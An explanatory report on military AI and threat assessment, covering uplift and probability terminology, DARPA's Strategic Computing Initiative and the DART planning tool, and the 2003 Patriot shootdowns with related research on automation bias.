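# Military AI before generative models, and what generative models add to national security threats

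## What military AI is and how a threat assessment judges it

Military AI is software that armed forces or intelligence services use for tasks that would otherwise need human judgement, whether the software follows written rules or learns from data. Some of it controls robots and autonomous weapons, but much of it does desk work, such as planning the movement of supplies, translating foreign documents or marking objects in aerial photographs. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines AI similarly, as any system that can do what would normally require human intelligence.

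Armed forces have used such software since the Cold War, but for most of that time only a state with a research budget could get it. In the early 2020s, companies began selling the public access to models that write text and computer code, so an intelligence service and a petty fraudster can now rent the same model. Officials therefore have to judge how much more an adversary can do with a tool that almost anyone can get, which was rarely a problem with earlier military AI.

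### Rules, classifiers, generative models and agents

In a rule-based system, engineers write rules in advance for what the software should do with each kind of input. The Patriot, an American air defence system, works largely this way. It compares the speed and flight path of a radar track with written criteria and labels the track accordingly. Anyone who can read the criteria can trace why the system applied a label. Rule-based systems are weak in situations the engineers did not foresee.

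Machine learning replaces the written criteria with examples. Developers feed a program many thousands of images that people have already labelled, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its labels mostly match theirs. It then labels images that nobody has looked at. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used this kind of software to pick out vehicles and people in drone video. Such a system only classifies or predicts, so it cannot write a report about a truck it has found.

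Generative models produce new text, images, audio or code. Large language models, which produce text and code, learn to continue a passage by training on an enormous body of writing, and further training teaches them to answer requests. US forces have since added language models to Maven so that staff can ask questions about its data in ordinary English. One language model can draft a supply plan, a fake news article and a working program, so it has more uses than a vehicle detector, including harmful ones such as forgery.

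An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a human directing each one. The model proposes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next command. In 2025 a Chinese state group that the AI company Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used an agent for most of the work in an espionage campaign. Systems often combine different kinds of AI. For example, an agent may use a classifier, and written rules may limit what either can do.

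### Capability, intent and opportunity

A threat assessment is an official judgement of what an adversary can do, intends to do and has the opportunity to do, with a stated likelihood. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 introduction to cyber operations, the *Cyber Primer*, describes the level of threat as the sum of capability, intent and opportunity. It ranks intent as the most critical, because intent explains why an adversary might act. If an adversary neither declares nor demonstrates its intent, analysts have to infer it from what they can observe. Capability is the adversary's strength and its ability to sustain that strength. Maintaining it costs money even when it isn't used. Opportunity varies the most. An adversary can create it or wait for the victim to make a mistake.

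Multiplication would be a closer description than "sum", because there is no threat if any one factor is zero. France could destroy British cities with its nuclear weapons, but British assessors don't treat it as a threat because it has no intention of attacking. A foreign intelligence service that can break into one brand of router poses no danger through those routers to a ministry that doesn't have any.

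British doctrine also sets a minimum for threat assessments. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-Intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* (2023) requires the assessor to identify the threat, give the main judgements about it, and state a degree of confidence. It also has intelligence staff describe both the "most likely" and the "most dangerous" course that an adversary could take. With AI, these two can differ greatly. The most likely result of a new model may be much more fraud and routine intrusion, while the most dangerous might be an attack on a power grid, and a reader who sees only one of them gets a poor picture of the risk.

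A new model mainly affects capability. It can also affect opportunity, for instance when the victim connects an insecure AI system to its own network. It does not make a government want to spy, but it may cut costs enough to make some operations affordable that the government had thought too expensive.

### Baseline and uplift

Assessors need to know how much a model adds to a threat, not just whether someone can misuse it, because any model can be misused, as can a word processor. The baseline is what an actor could already do without the technology, and uplift is the increase over that baseline due to the technology. Risk researchers have built this comparison into their methods. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which proposes common danger limits for AI companies, separates the harm that would occur without AI from the additional harm AI makes possible, for both cyber attacks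 and biological weapons.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks harm into factors: the number of actors, how often each one attacks in a year, how likely each step of the attack is to work, and how much damage a successful attack does. Its companion, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), names three ways AI can raise total harm. Volume uplift means more attacks, efficacy uplift means a better chance that an attack succeeds, and target uplift means the attacker can go after larger, richer or better defended victims.

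A large uplift in one factor can raise the total by much less, as an invented example shows. Suppose a gang of fraudsters writes 10 convincing emails a day. One recipient in 50 replies, so the gang gets a reply every five days. A gang member then tries to talk the person into paying, which works half the time, so the gang finds three victims in a 30-day month. It has enough people to handle two replies a day.

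Now the gang rents a language model and sends 1,000 emails a day. It gets 20 replies a day but can still handle only two, so it ends up with one victim a day, or 30 a month. Output has gone up a hundredfold but harm only tenfold, because the first 100 emails a day already bring all the replies the gang can handle. For the same reason, a defender could overrate a spam filter that stops 90 per cent of the new emails. The 100 that get through each day still bring two replies, enough for the gang to find its 30 victims a month.

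The gang's bottleneck is now talking to victims rather than writing emails. If it also uses the model for the conversations, it could reach 300 victims a month, unless it first runs out of bank accounts to receive the money. If the gang could always have hired a writer to produce 1,000 decent emails a day, the baseline was higher than it looked, and the model only made those emails cheaper.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the arithmetic. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company safety framework that counts only "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. Those tools now include capable language models, so a new model can show a large uplift against the first baseline and almost none against the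 second. The first baseline is the right one for asking what generative models as a class have changed, while the second suits a company deciding whether to release another model.

Measuring uplift is harder still. The cleanest method is a controlled trial, in which one group works on a task with the model and a similar group works without it. Even then, someone has to decide how much uplift is too much, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marks the company down for never giving a number. The two risk-modelling papers rely on experts to estimate how a model's test scores translate into real attacks, so their results reflect the experts' uncertainty. Real incidents have no control group, so investigators have to estimate the baseline from what similar attackers managed in earlier years.

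### What "unlikely" commits an assessor to

Ordinary words for likelihood mean different things to different readers. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed a common scale in the early 2000s, according to the UK government's own account, and British intelligence assessors now share an updated form of it. They call it the probability yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current bands:

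| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to about 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to about 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to about 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to about 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

Assessors express likelihood in words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look more exact than it is. The bands also discourage them from writing that something "might" happen without indicating how likely it is.

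Two of the terms are easy to misread. When the NCSC wrote in May 2025 that fully automated advanced cyber attacks were "unlikely" by 2027, it meant that they had a chance of roughly one in four to one in three. If an assessor calls ten unrelated events unlikely, about three of them should happen. A single such event happening is therefore very little evidence against the assessor, and a fair test needs a whole set of judgements. "Realistic possibility" means slightly worse than even odds on the yardstick, though it can be mistaken for a statement that an event merely cannot be ruled out. The term for that is "remote chance".

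Assessors rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, separately from how likely they think the event is. Confidence depends on how good the information is, how rigorously the analysts examined it, and how complex and fast-moving the subject is. An analyst with one decent source might call an attack likely with low confidence, to warn readers that the next report could change the judgement. AI's pace of change tends to lower confidence, because a new model can overturn a judgement within months.

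The analytical standards of PHIA, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, also state that analysts should separate judgements that draw on information from those that rest only on assumptions. The conditions attached to a forecast matter too, because the forecast would change without them. The NCSC saw a realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable by 2027, but only on the assumption that cyber defences lagged or stayed as they were.

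### Vulnerabilities, exploits, zero-days and patches

Much of the recent evidence on uplift comes from attacks on computers, and readers need four terms to follow it. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone make the software do something it should not. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, usually because the software's maker does not know about it. A patch is the maker's fix, which protects users only after they install it.

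The WannaCry attack of 2017, a case study in the UK government's primer, involved all four. The US National Security Agency had found a vulnerability in Microsoft Windows and written an exploit for it. The agency held a zero-day for as long as Microsoft did not know of the flaw. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. In May, WannaCry used the exploit to spread around the world and lock up computers whose owners had not installed the patch, including many in Britain's National Health Service.

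Attackers can learn from a patch that a flaw exists and roughly where to look, and they can go on using the flaw against everyone who is slow to update. The NCSC reported in 2025 that the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days. AI could help attackers find zero-days, which used to take rare skill, or turn known flaws into exploits faster, which mostly hurts organisations that update late. Defenders can run the same searches on their own software and fix what they find.

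### The offence-defence balance

Attackers and defenders can use the same tools, so an attacker's uplift does not by itself show that the world has become more dangerous. International relations scholars compare the two sides using the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed relative to what the defender spends. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines it for land war as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Glaser and Kaufmann were answering critics who complained that the concept had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure it.

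If a country has spent £100 million on guarding a border and an invader would need £300 million to break through, the balance is 3. A new weapon that halves the invader's cost lowers the balance to 1.5. Attack still costs more than defence, but the balance has shifted towards the attacker. If the defender can use the same weapon to get the same protection as before for £50 million, the balance returns to 3.

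For cyber operations, access to a network takes the place of territory, and salaries, computing and exploits take the place of forces. The comparison is imperfect because an attacker can use one exploit against a thousand networks, which an army can't do with a tank division. The ratio may also change as both sides spend more.

### Four questions for each case

There are several ways to misread a case in which someone has used a generative model for or against a state, and an assessor can avoid most of them by asking four questions.

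1. What was possible before? The answer should come from what comparable actors had actually done, with their costs and staffing where anyone has recorded them.
2. What did the model add? Speed, volume, skill and reach are different things, and only an addition at the bottleneck changes the result by much.
3. Who gained? An attacker's success has to be set beside what defenders can do with the same model, and how soon they can do it.
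4. How good is the evidence? The company that sells a model often holds the only full logs of its misuse, and it has an interest in how the story reads. Armed forces seldom publish the error rates of their own systems. A technical report that outsiders can check deserves more weight than either a press release or an anonymous briefing.

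## DART and the Strategic Computing Initiative: planning software, 1983 to 1991

The US Department of Defense began paying universities for AI research in the 1950s, according to Pyati's *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*. Much of the later money came through DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-term research. *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985) estimates that the agency historically gave about 10 per cent of its budget to computer science. Some of the money went to programs that processed language or played chess, and military funders also backed early machine translation.

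Laboratory results often failed to lead to anything a soldier could use. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, gives the example of programs that moved wooden blocks around a table, where researchers controlled everything. The same methods failed on cargo in a freight yard, where there was far more to keep track of than the computers of the time could handle. Expert systems, which follow rules supplied by human specialists, looked more promising, and a few had already proved profitable in business.

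### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative to advance chips, computers and AI software together until they produced machine intelligence. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) puts its total cost at just over $1 billion by 1993. DARPA commissioned this history, then withdrew its support, and never gave Roland and Shiman full access to its files. The total is still fairly reliable because Roland obtained the agency's spending records under the Freedom of Information Act.

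The initiative's two creators disagreed about its purpose. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund basic technology and see what uses came out of it. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would never accept that. Congress wanted concrete objectives, and many members were alarmed by the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese government programme to build computers for AI. Cooper therefore had the plan rewritten around three military projects with target dates. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* quotes the version sent to Congress in October 1983, which offered the prospect of "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" for reconnaissance and attack.

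DARPA planned to spend $95 million on the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1985 and $150 million a year after that. It spent $68 million in 1985 and had a little over $100 million available in each of the next two years. The budget peaked at $132 million in 1988. AI research itself received $19.8 million in 1986 and $22.9 million in 1987, only about a fifth of each year's budget. The rest went to work such as the demonstration projects and new kinds of computer.

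### The land vehicle, the pilot's assistant and the fleet

DARPA wanted the Autonomous Land Vehicle, the initiative's showpiece, to be a robot scout that could drive more than 30 miles across a battlefield, with a top speed of almost 40 miles an hour, while choosing its own route and avoiding obstacles. The agency estimated that the vision system alone would need to execute 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, when computers in 1983 could execute 30 to 40 million.

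In May 1985 the vehicle, an eight-wheeled box the size of a small lorry, followed a kilometre of paved road near Denver at a slow walking pace, taking just under 18 minutes. By November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometres an hour and could steer around plastic dustbins. That summer it had also become the first autonomous vehicle to drive across open country on a route it had worked out from a digital map.

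This was real progress, but the vehicle's vision system was poor. Shadows, mud on the tarmac, and low autumn sun on the pebbles in the road surface all caused errors. The engineers needed different road-following programs for different conditions. One worked only on flat ground, and another handled hills but not curves. Because public demonstrations were frequent, Martin Marietta, the contractor, could not risk an embarrassing failure, so it chose safe, off-the-shelf parts over the experimental software the project was supposed to encourage. The Army had never asked for a robot vehicle and showed little interest in this one. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

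The Pilot's Associate had a more enthusiastic customer, the Air Force. Its five planned expert systems would monitor the aircraft's condition, assess threats, plan the mission, suggest tactics and talk to the pilot. Lockheed, one of two lead contractors, demonstrated its version in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. The software dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission and advised the pilot on how to evade an attack. But it took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flight, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*.

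DARPA had expected this and was counting on faster computers to close the gap. But the expert systems also sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, which Lockheed's engineers found a way to reduce. The software still could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where the aircraft would end up after them. The project had stalled by about 1991 without reaching a working cockpit.

Naval battle management went much better. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, DARPA's contractors set up a test room near the operations centre and fed it the same data the staff received. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. The first expert system kept track of how ready each ship was and helped staff decide which ships to send where. By 1987 it did in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours, and the Navy was using it routinely.

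The version for ships went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in 1986, and the Navy found it useful even though it could not keep up with events in real time. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon University had no security clearances, so they built it with made-up data and handed it over twice a year to the Navy, which loaded the real data.

### Where the money went

In late 1985 Congress cut military research funding, and President Reagan signed a law requiring automatic cuts across the federal budget. Reagan then exempted military pay and the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile defence programme, so the rest of the Pentagon had to absorb their share of the cuts. DARPA's technical offices lost a total of $121 million. Carnegie Mellon received one experimental vehicle of its own instead of the five it had hoped for.

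The budget recovered in 1988, so money alone doesn't explain the outcome. DARPA's managers had also lost faith in the central idea of Kahn's plan, which was that general-purpose AI, such as one expert-system package or one vision program, could serve many different projects. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in 1985, doubted this would work, because a program that could find a road could not be reused to inspect parts in a factory. Jack Schwartz, who followed in 1987, cut the AI budget. Another manager, Stephen Squires, had become focused on building faster computers for scientific work, and that work split off into a separate programme with a good part of the money. Strategic Computing ended in June 1993, and few people noticed.

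Speech recognition was an exception to the disappointment. By late 1989 a program called Sphinx could recognise a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy. Barry Boehm, who took charge in November 1989, restored the AI funding that Schwartz had cut, but chose smaller, better-defined applications, including DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool.

### How planners used DART

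To move an army overseas, US planners work from a very long table. Each line describes a unit or a batch of supplies and lists the number of people, the amount of cargo, the starting point, the ports of departure and arrival, and the dates by which it must be ready to leave and must arrive. Planners also need separate data on which ships and aircraft they have, how much each can carry and how much traffic each port can take.

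Planning is difficult because everything shares the same transport. In a simplified example, a brigade in Germany has 600 vehicles that must reach Saudi Arabia within 30 days, and the planners have two ships that carry 200 vehicles each. Loading takes a day, the voyage 12 days and unloading another day, so 400 vehicles are ashore on day 14. The ships get back to Germany on day 26, and the remaining 200 vehicles are ashore on day 40, ten days late. A third ship would solve the problem, but if the planners take it from an artillery unit, they have to check whether the artillery will now be late. The two units may also need the same berth on the same morning.

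Before DART, staff did most of this planning by hand. They listed the available ships and aircraft, decided how to load and route them, and then looked for where the plan failed. Steve Cross, the DARPA manager in charge of DART, compared the work to that of monks copying manuscripts by candlelight. Planning a major move took days, weeks or longer.

DART kept the table in a database that planners could view and edit on screen. It simulated the movement and compared the results with the dates in the plan to show which loads would be late or had no transport. Planners could then change a port, a date or a ship and run the plan again. This cut the work to hours, by Roland and Shiman's account, and gave staff time to compare several plans instead of settling for the first one that worked. Cross also wanted planners to be able to reuse parts of old plans and produce dummy plans to deceive an enemy.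 DART was decision support software, which sorts information or proposes actions while a human formally decides.

Plans made with DART covered up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

DART also fitted into an existing procedure, so officers did not have to invent a new job for the software or collect a new kind of data for it. In the crisis planning Tate describes, one team drafts a rough plan that sets out the forces, their timing and the airfields they will use. Staff at US Transportation Command, which runs military transport, advise on the risks of each location and use DART to analyse the movements.

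Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United States began building up forces in Saudi Arabia under the name Operation Desert Shield. As the build-up started, according to Hedberg (2002), Ted Kral, a manager at the research company BBN, had the idea of using AI to help plan the movement of troops and equipment from Europe. The developers were still working on the tool, DART, during the deployment, and planners used a hurried early version to move VII Corps, a large armoured force, from Europe to the Gulf. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992), the contractors' formal account of how the system worked, is dated December 1992, nearly two years after the war.

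### Did DART pay for 30 years of research?

DART is best known for the claim that it repaid DARPA's investment in AI. In Hedberg's version, it repaid all 30 years of investment within a few months. Hedberg attributes this to Victor Reis, DARPA's director from April 1990 to June 1991. Another widely repeated version dates the payback to 1995, which is hard to reconcile with "a few months". Roland and Shiman repeat a more modest claim, that DART did enough for the war effort to justify what DARPA had spent on AI during Strategic Computing alone, but they name no source for it.

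None of these versions includes a calculation. Reis was in office during the war and may well have heard from commanders how useful DART was, but he also headed the agency that had spent the money.

Calculating DART's savings properly would require knowing which voyages and flights it made unnecessary and the cost of each. It would also require estimating how well the same staff would have done by hand, and there was no second Gulf deployment without DART for comparison. DART also arrived too late to save anything on the forces that had already moved.

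The cost is easier to guess, at least for the modest version of the claim. If AI research within Strategic Computing cost about $20 million a year, ten years of it would have cost about $200 million, not counting the demonstration projects. The Gulf War was expensive enough that saving that much was possible. Thirty years of DARPA's AI spending would be harder to recoup. Until someone produces the figures, the claim is best read as a senior official's praise for a useful tool.

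### Why the planning tools worked

DART and the land vehicle came out of the same programme but had different outcomes. In explaining why, Roland and Shiman put much weight on the customer's involvement. The Navy helped to design its system and paid part of the cost, while the Army had little involvement in the land vehicle. Customer support can't be the whole explanation, because the Pilot's Associate stalled even though the Air Force was enthusiastic about it.

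The kind of information each system used probably mattered more. DART and the Pearl Harbor system worked from records that military staff already kept, in which a ship had a name, a position and a list of faults. The land vehicle had to find the road in a camera image before it could plan anything, and the Pilot's Associate had to work out what other aircraft were doing from imperfect sensor readings. The planners also had more time. Producing a transport plan in two hours instead of two weeks was a great improvement, and an officer could question a strange result before any ship sailed. A pilot under attack needed advice before the missile arrived.

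People who have studied the programme disagree about whether the money was well spent. Salisbury argues that the useful by-products were small compared with the cost and the original promises. Roland and Shiman judge that DARPA probably spent the money as effectively as any government research programme does. Some of the general research did contribute to the practical tools. For example, the program that let staff at Pearl Harbor ask the computer questions in ordinary English came from research that Strategic Computing supported.

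The evidence against the timetable is stronger than the evidence against the research. DARPA started work on the applications at the same time as the technology they depended on, and sometimes earlier. Martin Marietta got its contract to build the land vehicle in August 1984, but the first of the university teams that were supposed to develop its computer vision did not get a contract until January 1985.

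## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: automated air defence under human supervision

Transport planners could spend hours checking a plan they had made with DART, but an air defence crew may have a minute to decide whether a radar contact is a missile, an enemy aircraft or a friendly one. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that appears 30 kilometres away will arrive in 100 seconds. If the interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach it, the crew has 70 seconds for everything else. If ten missiles arrive together, the crew has seven seconds for each. This is why armed forces automated air and missile defence early, and why some of these systems can fire without human approval.

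### From detection to launch

Air defence has four steps. First, radar detects an object, and software joins the successive echoes into a track. Second, the software applies written criteria to classify the track. It also sends a coded radio query, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Silence does not prove that the aircraft is hostile, because the equipment may be broken. Third, the software ranks the threats so that the crew deals with the most urgent first. Fourth, it calculates where an interceptor can meet the target, and either a person or the software launches the interceptor.

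Patriot, the US Army's system, and Aegis, the Navy's ship-based one, can both run with different amounts of human control. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare their modes:

| System and mode | What the software does | What the human may do |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Identifies and ranks threats | Must order each engagement |
| Patriot, automatic | Also fires at threats that meet set criteria | May halt an engagement |
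| Aegis, "Auto SM" | Identifies threats and alerts the crew | Must order each engagement |
| Aegis, "Auto-Special" | Also fires at threats that meet set criteria | May halt an engagement |

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) says that Phalanx, a radar-guided gun used as a ship's last defence, can also select and fire at targets under defined conditions without a human pulling the trigger for each shot.

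Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the history of its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars*. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot operated in much more crowded skies, and the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode when it first fielded the system in the 1980s.

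That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army came home very confident in Patriot, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, without effect. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

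### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado at about 18,000 feet as the aircraft returned to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The ministry's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), gives a fairly full account of what happened on the ground.

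The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The crew's display showed the symbol for such a missile, heading straight for them. An identification friend or foe (IFF) query brought no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the aircraft's path changed.

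The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had passed a check on the ground, but investigators found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause of an IFF failure was a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

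A human crew decided to fire, but the software had given them a wrong label and they had very little basis for questioning it.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had the batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

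On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 on a bombing run near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as CBS News reported. The order had left the crews no time to approve the shot. They could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, and an Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer for not stopping the engagement. Hawley considers that unfair and thinks the board judged with hindsight.

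Accounts differ on what the operators saw on their screens. US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley, who worked on the Army's later study of human error in the shootdowns, says that the track was false and came from electromagnetic interference. In his account, the interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, better identification of aircraft might not have saved White, because no aircraft had produced the track.

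### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's whole record in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and one as a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage.

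The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot's two wrong shots amount to roughly one for every 20,000 flights. They were a much larger share of its engagements, two of 11, or 18 per cent, because there were only nine real missiles to shoot at. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. The automatic mode was suited to heavy missile attacks, but crews were using it when the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

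The board identified three shortfalls. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Air defence systems did not share their tracks reliably, so a battery could be working largely alone. Finally, Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The board wanted operators to have more control.

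More control also makes it harder for air defences to respond in time. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so Hawley thinks the order made Patriot effectively unusable. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles after that.

Human supervision also helps little when people are bad at the task. An operator may watch a working system for months and then have to spot its one mistake. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, described this as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army has since taught crews how to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley still thought their training was too short and they moved on before they became really good at the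 job.

### Automation bias and the experiments on it

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita see it in the Patriot crews, whom the Army had taught to react quickly and trust the system. The Tornado case only partly fits the definition. The crew that shot down the Tornado had hardly any other evidence and followed their training, so much of the misplaced trust was the Army's rather than theirs.

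In an experiment, researchers know what each person could see. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to use features of an aircraft's shape to identify whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

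Participants who received advice switched 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated switching rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people rely on AI too much. When the adviser was thoroughly tested, however, people switched more often for the human analyst than for the algorithm.

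The main weakness is that a switch counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice. The curve therefore shows who relies on AI more, but it doesn't clearly show who relies on it too much.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin came closer to measuring the bias itself in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, against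 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make undue distrust far more common than undue trust. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who kept that answer was not rejecting the advice. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice. The paper's count is 516, nearly all of them.

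The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is better supported, though military training may not be the cause. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, and they knew more about AI. They could also check the advice against a picture, which the Patriot crews could not do with a symbol on a radar screen. Staff who approve targets that software proposes, as in later versions of Project Maven, may or may not be able to make such a check.

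### The *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*

Defenders of automation can reply that people also shoot down the wrong aircraft, even when the machine's data are good. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its crew misidentified the aircraft and its captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

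The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. An operator picked up a military IFF code, which the airliner was not sending, and announced an F-14 fighter. The operator had probably left the IFF equipment pointed at the airfield, where it may have caught another aircraft's signal. The airliner kept flying towards the ship and did not answer warnings, and Rogers, the ship's captain, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

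In the last half-minute before he did, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending as if to attack, but it was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet. The Aegis sensor data were accurate, and nobody fully explained how the crew misread them.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita go further and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Crowe's review contradicts this, stating that Aegis could not identify aircraft types and left that to human judgement. The crew misread a correct altitude rather than overruling a correct identification. Crowe thought it unlikely that the altitude report was decisive, given how much else was uncertain and how little time was left. He also thought that without the F-14 label the crew would have kept treating the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile" and would probably have acted the same way. But he was defending the crew and put most of the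 blame on Iran, so his view of how much these errors mattered calls for some caution.

The *Vincennes* case is a good argument for software that warns a crew when their reports contradict the sensors. Crowe recommended that Aegis's large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The case is a much weaker argument for automatic firing, because the airliner was approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings, and a system with criteria as broad as Patriot's in 2003 might also have classified it as a threat.

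Poor data and human error can also occur together. In December 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthis, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The downed jet's crew ejected and survived. IFF had failed again, and so had the radar on an early-warning aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser's screens showed the jets only as "unknown", and the ship's crew mistook them for cruise missiles. The US Navy blamed, among other things, a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of its group, and spent $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

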